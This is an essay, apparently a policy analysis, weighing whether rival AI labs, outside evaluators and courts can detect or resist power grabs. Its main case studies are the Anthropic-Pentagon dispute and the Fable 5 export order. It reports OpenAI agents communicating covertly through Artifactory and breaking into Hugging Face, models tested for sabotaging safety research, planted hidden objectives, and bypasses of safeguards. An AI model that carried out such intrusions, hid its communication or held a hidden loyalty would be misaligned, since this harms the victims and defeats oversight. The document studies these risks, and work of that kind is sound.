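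The exchange also depended on goodwill. On August 1, 2025, a few weeks before the results came out, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing, but it was free to refuse, and a lab with something to hide probably would refuse.

If a lab found a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model, publishing the finding would win it customers, so people would reasonably suspect its motives. The lab could address that suspicion by also publishing the test, so that a university or a journalist with access to the same model could repeat it. If the model wasn't on sale, or the developer quickly withdrew it, the lab would have much less evidence to show. The lab could also go privately to officials, as Amazon reportedly did about Anthropic's Fable 5, but that wouldn't help if the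 officials were part of the plot.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outsiders eventually found out about the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, in which powerful AI did something seriously wrong inside a leading lab. The break-in wasn't a power grab, and nobody seems to have intended it.

Warning signs appeared inside OpenAI two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were communicating in unexpected ways through Artifactory, a store for software packages. In early July they compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then attacked Hugging Face from July 9 to July 13, as Fortune (2026) reported, and took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

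Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it had detected and analyzed the attack "largely with AI of our own". It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the effects of the attack, apparently unaware that OpenAI itself was the source.

OpenAI worked this out on July 20, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. While investigating its own systems, it had found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. On July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI publicly said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

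The victim exposed the attack, not a competing frontier lab or an evaluator. It was able to because the agents had left evidence on its computers and it had AI good enough to interpret it. This supports spreading capable AI widely, including to organizations that will never train a frontier model. It is weaker support for competition between labs. Anthropic and Google could not have tested the model that did most of the damage beforehand, because it was a research model for internal use only.

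Hugging Face also relied on OpenAI's honesty to learn who was responsible. A lab chief who had ordered the attack would have kept quiet on July 20. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, so investigators might have traced it anyway, but that would have taken longer and might have failed.

In the outside investigation that followed, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues write that the investigators had to stick to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. METR stated that, apart from any removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's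 conclusions.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, August 26, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company still left some things undisclosed. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for much deeper investigations of such incidents, to establish whether the agents had tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs had caused the behavior. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A court investigating an attempted coup might not have time for a full investigation.

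### Assessors inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

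OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators who don't sell models are better placed than rival labs to get the access that the Marks experiment suggests auditors need, because labs wouldn't show a competitor that much. These evaluators can also see the records that would reveal a secret model or unlawful use, if the agreed scope covers those records.

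Some evidence suggests that outside reviewers notice things the labs miss. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it mostly agreed, but it pointed to minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment hadn't caught and suspected there was more. Governments can employ such reviewers too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them not yet released, would sabotage safety research in a simulated lab.

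Evaluators could probably do most of the work of detecting a hidden power grab even if there were no rival labs. A national project could admit METR as easily as Anthropic did, and Congress could require it to. But evaluators depend on competing labs in ways that are easy to overlook.

One is the tools they use. The AI investigators in the experiments above were mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude. If there are several labs, METR can use one lab's AI to examine another's, but with a single national project it might have to choose between the project's own AI and a weaker open-weight model.

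Competition between labs also gives outside evaluators bargaining power. Bank examiners have legal powers, but METR is inside Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies agreed to let it in. If Anthropic threw METR out while OpenAI let it stay, customers and reporters would ask why. The director of a single national project could throw evaluators out and say that security required it, and no comparable lab would be letting them stay to make that look strange. A law could give evaluators the right to stay, but they would still need a court or a congressional committee to enforce it quickly.

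Evaluators also depend on clients for income. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to rely less on payments from the companies they audit, and want rules that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. With one national project, the government might be the only possible client.

Rival labs and evaluators therefore make each other more useful. If a country could have only one, evaluators with full access would probably be better at detecting a secret loyalty than rivals with none. But revoking the evaluators' access would be much easier than eliminating the rival labs.

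### Dual_EC_DRBG

Cryptographers have already had to decide whether a government agency had hidden something in a widely used technology. Encryption relies on random numbers, and a spy who can predict them can often read the messages. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had championed one called Dual_EC_DRBG.

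In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, gave a short talk at a cryptography conference about a possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve.

- The generator holds a secret number *s*.
- It outputs most of the digits that describe the point *sQ*.
- It uses the point *sP* to make its next secret number.

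The standard didn't explain where *P* and *Q* came from. If whoever chose them knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they could multiply the point *sQ* by *d* to get *dsQ* = *sP*, which gives the next secret number and all the generator's later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but they could recover *sQ* by trying only about 65,000 possibilities.

Shumow and Ferguson didn't claim that the NSA knew such a number, and nothing in the published standard could have shown whether it did. Bruce Schneier publicized their finding that November and advised people not to use the method.

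Over the next six years, NIST kept the method in its standard, Microsoft itself added it to Windows as an option, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in a popular toolkit for programmers. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Within days NIST advised against using the method, and RSA soon told its customers to stop using it. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the method the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

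NIST dropped the method from its draft standard in 2014 and from the final revision in 2015, about eight years after the warning. In the meantime, firewalls made by the network equipment company Juniper were using it. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in those firewalls. Researchers later showed that someone had replaced Juniper's point *Q* in 2012, which could have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

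Independent experts found the flaw about a year after the standard came out and said so publicly without losing their jobs. They also had better access than a rival AI lab would, since the whole method was public. Even so, they could show only that a back door was possible, and the evidence that persuaded officials came from an insider with documents.

The work didn't require a competitor either. Microsoft wasn't the NSA's rival, and a university cryptographer could have done it. The experts needed skill, independence and something to examine. In AI, though, few people outside the leading labs have comparable skill and computing power. That is the main reason to expect more from rival labs than from universities.

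A hidden loyalty might sometimes be easier to prove than the back door was. If a lab found a situation in which a competitor's model reliably betrayed its user, others could watch it happen. But if the government reacted as slowly as it did to Shumow and Ferguson, a plotter could be in power long before anyone withdrew the model.

### Faults that every model shares

If rival labs use their own AI systems to check each other, the checks are more useful when those systems make different mistakes. Suppose two auditors each miss half of all hidden loyalties. If their failures are unrelated, both miss a given loyalty only 25% of the time. If the second auditor misses 80% of whatever the first one missed, both fail 40% of the time, which is only a little better than the 50% for one auditor alone.

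Models from different developers make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

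*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found the same trend toward more similar mistakes as models improve. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Together, these findings are worrying for the hope that several equally strong labs will check one another, because the most evenly matched rivals may also be the most likely to miss the same problems.

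These studies are about exam questions and grading, so they don't directly show that two labs' models would miss the same hidden loyalty. A loyalty planted by one lab chief would presumably be peculiar to that lab's models, which could make it stand out. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses this idea, comparing a model's internals with those of a panel of other models and examining what is left over. In tests on two open-weight models, the method revealed planted objectives such as promoting an invented brand of dessert.

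That is a good reason to want several independently trained models, since an auditor with only one family of models has nothing to compare it with. But none of the models on the panel had the planted objectives. If they had shared them, the objectives would probably have looked normal in the comparison.

Some faults appear across the industry, as the intrusions by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models showed. A model that is also prone to intrusions might misjudge whether another model's break-in was worth reporting. A lab that wants a second opinion may therefore do better with a somewhat weaker model trained very differently, or with a person who reads the transcripts, as Anthropic's human auditor did.

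## Can private labs refuse or resist a government?

If a president asked a private lab to help with a power grab, the lab could refuse to supply its AI. It could also provide its AI to the people trying to stop the president, such as judges, members of Congress, reporters and officials in other agencies. Either way, the lab would then have to withstand any government retaliation.

Withstanding coercion is the hardest of these for a company. A government can arrest a chief executive and hold up licenses, visas and contracts. A lab can challenge these actions in court, but that helps only as long as judges will rule against the president and officials will obey the rulings. Someone attempting a power grab would try to stop judges from issuing such rulings and officials from obeying them.

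The US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic twice in 2026. Neither episode was a power grab, but they show which tools a government has, how fast those tools work, and what competitors do in the meantime.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and these restrictions caused little trouble for a long time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

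That fall the Pentagon wanted Claude on its generative AI portal. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic didn't think the law was enough. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own, and that weapons that did so couldn't be relied on to show the judgment of professional troops.

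The dispute wasn't about a coup, and Hegseth insisted that he wanted only lawful uses. But a president who meant to stay in office illegally would want to know who was organizing against him and to have weapons that would carry out any order. A promise to use AI lawfully is weak protection against such a president, because the executive branch's lawyers first decide what is lawful, and the courts may take months to correct them.

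Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier as a danger to its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

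Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. It was also unclear how much the Defense Production Act would let Hegseth do. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this depended on what the government demanded. Ordering a company to hand over a product it already makes is a fairly traditional use of the law, but ordering it to train a new model that refuses less would be much more unusual.

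Anthropic refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that depended on them six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

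Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic was much more dangerous to the company than losing its own contract, which was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

### The government's case

The government had a reasonable argument about democracy. Voters elect the president, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that can forbid lawful military operations has a power that most people wouldn't want a defense contractor to have. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that commanders can't make plans that depend on a supplier that reserves control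 over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and filed a brief supporting the government.

Under Secretary of War Emil Michael said that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Lin, the judge who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

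The other, technical argument was that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it could change how the model behaves without telling the Pentagon. Government lawyers wrote that the company might do this to enforce its own moral judgments, even after agreeing to the Pentagon's terms. At a hearing in May, they also spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

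Anyone who worries about secret loyalties should take this argument seriously, because a lab chief who can build a hidden refusal into a military model can also build in a hidden allegiance. But every frontier lab has this ability, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so excluding one lab doesn't solve the problem. The argument better supports auditing models thoroughly, using several suppliers whose models monitor each other, or having the government train its own AI.

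Anthropic replied that a model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read what officials type into it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. This evidence helped Anthropic in court, but it is discouraging for people who hope that labs will restrain governments. Anthropic's two limits on military use were promises in a contract, and the company could not have detected or stopped officials who used an installed copy of Claude to spy on the opposition.

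A lab that could switch off the AI it supplies to the army would be a stronger check on a president. It would also threaten everyone else, since its chief could disable part of the army during a war, or demand something in exchange for not doing so.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon used two different laws against Anthropic, which challenged them in two courts on March 9.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
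|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic. She was also struck that on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

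The appeals court applied the broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But Anthropic shaped Claude's behavior through training, and the Pentagon would keep needing new versions, so Anthropic's inability to change old ones didn't rule out a risk. The judges also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

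Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the majority is right, the Pentagon can use this law against any AI lab, since they all train their own models. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk.

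On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

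For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't cut Anthropic off from the rest of the economy. The courts have protected the company's ability to survive a refusal, but they haven't given it any say over what the military does with AI.

The courts were also much slower than the executive branch. Agencies began dropping Claude on the day of Trump's order, and Lin's injunction came 27 days later. The appeals court took more than six months to decide. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges interfering during a military conflict. A president attempting a power grab would probably claim an emergency too.

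The government appealed Lin's March injunction but didn't ask for an emergency order to suspend it. A president who had decided to stay in power illegally might ignore such an injunction, which would leave Anthropic with no protection.

### What the rival labs did

On February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply classified military systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deal that allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI also listed three limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no automated high-stakes decisions. The first two are close to Anthropic's.

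According to The Decoder, the companies differed over how to protect those limits. Anthropic wanted a contract that forbade the two uses even if they were lawful, because it thought the law had gaps. OpenAI accepted the law as the standard and relied more on technical safeguards. It runs its models only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field, and operates its own safety systems, including software that checks whether anyone is crossing the limits.

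OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. The specialized version of Claude had a monitor that couldn't intervene and whose results Anthropic couldn't see, whereas OpenAI can run and update its safeguards during use. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier could interfere with its AI, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it at least as much. That makes it harder to believe that technical risk was the main reason for designating Anthropic. Still, the Pentagon might reasonably have trusted a supplier that accepted its terms more than one that refused them.

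In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the protections in the OpenAI deal "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologized for the tone and said the message didn't reflect his considered views.

Google and xAI also supply the Pentagon's AI portal. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so both companies have presumably accepted it.

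OpenAI told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labeled a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. This support was useful, but less useful than declining the contract would have been.

Employees of rival labs went further. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief warning that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. Staff from OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the appeal, "in their personal capacities". The list of briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) includes industry associations, retired officers and Catholic theologians, but no rival lab under its own name.

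### Refusing when somebody else will sell

Competition made Anthropic easy to replace. Hegseth could let the deadline pass because he had other suppliers, and one of them signed the same day. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic promised to keep supplying the model at nominal cost during the transition. The military therefore lost at most some quality and convenience from one company's refusal.

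A lab's refusal would obstruct a power grab only if the plotters needed something they couldn't get elsewhere in time. If a president needed a new model trained within a week, one lab's refusal might ruin the plan. But with a year to prepare, he could find a willing supplier first, unless every lab refused, which would depend on how many labs there were and how alike they were. He could also keep using whatever models the government had already installed.

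But competition may also have made it safer for Anthropic to refuse. If Claude had been the only good model, the Pentagon would have had a much stronger reason to carry out its threat to compel the company, and a court might have been more sympathetic to the Pentagon. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That argument would have been harder to make if the government had had no other good model to buy.

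Anthropic's private customers also helped it resist the government. A company that sold only to the government would have lost all its business on February 27. Anthropic could give up its military business and still pay its staff, an advantage a public laboratory like Livermore has never had. Hegseth's attempt to scare off Anthropic's private customers suggests he understood their importance.

Anthropic regained some leverage when it pulled ahead of its competitors. On April 7, it announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. By mid-April, Amodei was meeting senior White House officials to discuss working together on it, seven weeks after the president had said the government would not do business with Anthropic again. By then, news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

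People who want rival labs to audit and monitor each other want them to be about equally capable, but the more alike the labs are, the more easily a government can replace one that refuses, which complicates the case for several labs. A lab that is far ahead is harder to replace, so its refusal matters more, but its chief also has the best chance of seizing power.

Anthropic's refusal probably did more good by alerting people than by obstructing the Pentagon. Because the company refused publicly, Congress and the public learned that the Pentagon wanted the restrictions removed and could debate it. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the threat to use the Defense Production Act. OpenAI had to explain its own terms in public, which it might not have done if Anthropic had quietly signed.

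### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all its customers. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was for selected users.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order used export-control law, which treats showing sensitive technology to a foreigner as a kind of export. It required a license for each foreign user rather than permanently banning access (Digital Applied, 2026).

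Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign, especially in the time available. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and hadn't heard about any national security threat beforehand, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

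The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, described an Amazon report on how users could bypass the safeguards and get the abilities of Mythos 5. The White House feared that China could get access. Amodei told officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass.

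Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power, but it also sells its own AI models. Its warning may have been sincere, and it is a good example of the outside testing that the case for several labs relies on. But the report went to the executive branch, and the order that followed ended with everyone losing access to the model. A president who wanted to silence a lab could use a competitor's honest complaint as an excuse.

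Both models were still offline on June 20 while Anthropic negotiated with the government to restore them, though the suspension turned out to be temporary. In March, Anthropic had gone to court within days of receiving the Pentagon's letter, but in June it obeyed the order before arguing against it. Disobeying an export order can be a crime, and a lab that can't tell its foreign users from its American ones has to cut off both to comply.

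The June order gives people who hope labs will supply AI to a government's opponents more reason to worry than the Pentagon dispute does. In February the government stopped using Claude and tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, but newspapers, opposition parties and other private customers with no military business could still use Claude. In June Anthropic withdrew its best models from all of these customers within hours because of a single letter, with no vote in Congress or hearing before a judge.

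They could still turn to OpenAI or Google, which was the main benefit of having several labs. With only one lab, everyone outside the government would have had to use older or weaker AI. But nothing obvious prevents the Commerce Department from sending every lab the same letter. If it did, only copies of open-weight models would be sure to keep working.

Even Congress and the courts might depend on the executive branch for their AI. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of government through the General Services Administration, the executive branch's purchasing agency. On February 27 the agency took only hours to suspend Anthropic's models on its AI platform. If Congress expected to need AI against a president, it would do better to sign its own contracts with several labs and run some models on its own computers.

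### The same disputes inside a national project

If a national project had absorbed Anthropic before 2026, the Pentagon wouldn't have needed to negotiate over "all lawful uses", because both sides would have worked for the president. A project director who objected to mass surveillance could have been fired the same day. Staff who objected could have complained to their superiors, gone to an inspector general or a member of Congress, or resigned.

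Under a single national project, there would almost certainly have been no lawsuit like Anthropic's. The company sued as a private speaker whom the government had punished for its opinions. Courts let the government restrict its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional for the general public, as Judge Lin noted in her order. A lab inside the executive branch also usually can't sue the president.

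Outsiders also learned more because Anthropic sued. Anthropic itself didn't see the documents behind its designation until after it filed the lawsuit. The case made public three months of correspondence, Hegseth's remarks at the February meeting, and a four-page memo containing the government's whole rationale. A congressional committee could have demanded similar papers from a national project, but the president's party might control the committee, and officials could have classified the papers.

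The strongest reply is that a national project could have had better rules from the start. Anthropic's restrictions bound the Pentagon only while it used Claude. If Congress had banned a national project from conducting mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon couldn't have avoided the ban by switching to OpenAI. That would be an improvement, but Congress can impose the same rule on military use of private AI without merging the labs.

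If a national project had kept its best model secret, the June episode might not have happened. There would have been no public version to recall, no customers to complain and no Amazon researchers trying to get around the model's safeguards. China might have found it harder to use the model. But Americans outside the project would have been permanently in the position of Anthropic's customers on the evening of June 12, perhaps without knowing it.

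### If the researchers walk out

So far the government has pressured Anthropic without trying to run it. A forced takeover might fail because the people who make a lab valuable would leave. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, describes how this could happen.

In jhallard's scenario, the government first seizes an existing model, but competitors have better ones within about three months. The government then demands the newest model and discovers that it refuses some military requests because of how the lab trained it. After a legal fight, the government forces the lab to train a more obedient version. The staff comply, but slowly, and three or four important researchers quit, leaving others to take over systems they don't understand. Investors become nervous, and the government rescues the company in exchange for board seats.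 Security rules slow the work further, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

Parts of this argument are plausible. Much of what researchers know about training a model isn't written down. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the best researchers are already rich enough to quit on principle. Meta paid enormous sums for researchers from other labs and still hadn't caught up when jhallard was writing. If a company can't easily buy a successful team, a government probably can't create one by order either.

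The government can make it harder for researchers to leave a lab. Many are in the country on work visas, which officials could renew quickly for people at a favored lab and slowly for everyone else. Threatening to quit is also more effective when researchers have another lab to go to. If the government merged all the labs, American researchers who quit would have to give up frontier work or move abroad.

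Labs are trying to automate their researchers' work, which could weaken their ability to resist a government. As jhallard says, a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people stops working when a government coerces it, but one run by 15 executives and a lot of AI is more like an ordinary defense contractor. The government is good at pressuring executives. It may not need to seize a lab if it waits until the lab no longer needs the people who could quit. Nobody knows whether AI will replace the last 50 or so researchers, and if it doesn't, they might keep a great deal of power.

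Even today, a walkout by researchers would do more to stop a government that wants to lead the world in AI than one that wants to seize power at home. To stay ahead of China, the government would need the lab to keep producing better models for years. Seizing power might take only a few weeks with the current model, which would keep running after the researchers left.

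## Do more centers make a power grab more or less likely?

An additional lab might expose a power grab, attempt one itself, or supply AI to a president whom other labs have refused. A simple mathematical model shows how good labs would have to be at exposing each other's power grabs for additional labs to reduce the overall risk.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose there are *n* labs that act independently of one another. Over some period, perhaps a decade, each lab

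- refuses an unlawful request from the president with probability *r* = 0.7,
- exposes a given power grab by somebody else with probability *d* = 0.3, and
- has a chief who attempts a power grab with probability *p* = 0.02.

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The value of *d* is close to the success rate of the chat-only AI auditor in *AuditBench*, but that auditor didn't have to go public and risk retaliation.

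| | Formula | One lab | Five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab refuses the president | *r*^*n* | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Another lab exposes a given power grab | 1 − (1 − *d*)^(*n* − 1) | 0 | 0.76 |
| At least one lab chief attempts a power grab | 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Refusal is less likely to stop the president when there are five labs, because the president needs only one willing supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms. But having more labs also makes a plot more likely to be exposed, since it stays hidden only if all four of the other labs fail to expose it, which happens 24% of the time.

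Comparing one lab with five in the model also requires an estimate of how often attempts succeed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%. AI-enabled coups might be quite different, but half is a reasonable starting point.

With one lab, the chance that its chief seizes power is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. Five labs produce nearly five times as many attempts, so having five labs is safer only if the success rate falls from 50% to about 10%. Even if every exposed attempt fails, half of the 24% that stay hidden succeed, so exposure lowers the success rate only to 12%. The total risk is about 1.2%, slightly higher than with a single lab.

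The result is sensitive to how well labs can see each other's plots and to whether exposing a plot stops it. Here is the chance that some lab chief seizes power:

| Labs | *d* = 0.3, exposure always stops the attempt | *d* = 0.3, exposure stops half of attempts | *d* = 0.6, exposure always stops the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
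| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

A second lab doubles the number of people who might attempt a power grab but gives each lab only one watcher. If labs are poor at catching each other's plots, two or three labs are more dangerous than one, and it takes seven to bring the risk clearly below that of a single lab. If each lab catches more than half of the others' plots, every extra lab reduces the risk. But if exposing a plot stops it only half the time, adding labs increases the risk however many there are.

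These figures assume that the labs' failures are unrelated. If the rivals instead behave identically half the time, perhaps because they use similar auditing tools or fear the same regulator, the chance of exposure drops from 0.76 to about 0.53, and the risk from lab chiefs rises to about 2.3%. But similarity also makes a unanimous refusal more likely. If the labs all make the same decision half the time, perhaps because they share red lines, the chance that all five refuse the president rises from 0.17 to about 0.43.

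### When the plotter is the president

There is only one president no matter how many labs there are, so extra labs don't add attempts of this kind. For simplicity, suppose a president who gets the AI succeeds unless someone stops him.

If a single private lab refuses 70% of the time, someone attempting a power grab succeeds 30% of the time. With five such labs, he gets the AI from at least one of them 83% of the time, but the other four have a 76% chance of exposing him. If exposure always stopped him, he would succeed only 20% of the time. Five labs are safer than one as long as exposure stops him more than about 84% of the time.

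Leaders who try to stay in office beyond their constitutional terms by unconstitutional means have usually succeeded, even though most such moves are hard to hide. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) collected 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded. In 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru openly dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. Because a head of state starts with lawful authority, many people will obey him while they wait for someone else to decide whether his orders are legal.

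If exposure stopped a president only 23% of the time, which is the failure rate in Zhu's cases, he would succeed 69% of the time with five labs, far more often than the 30% with one independent lab. But a 70% refusal rate is much too high for a national project whose director he can fire. If that director refused 20% of the time, the president would succeed 80% of the time, and five private labs would be somewhat safer. The comparison for a president therefore depends mostly on how independent the head of the single project is.

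### What the model leaves out

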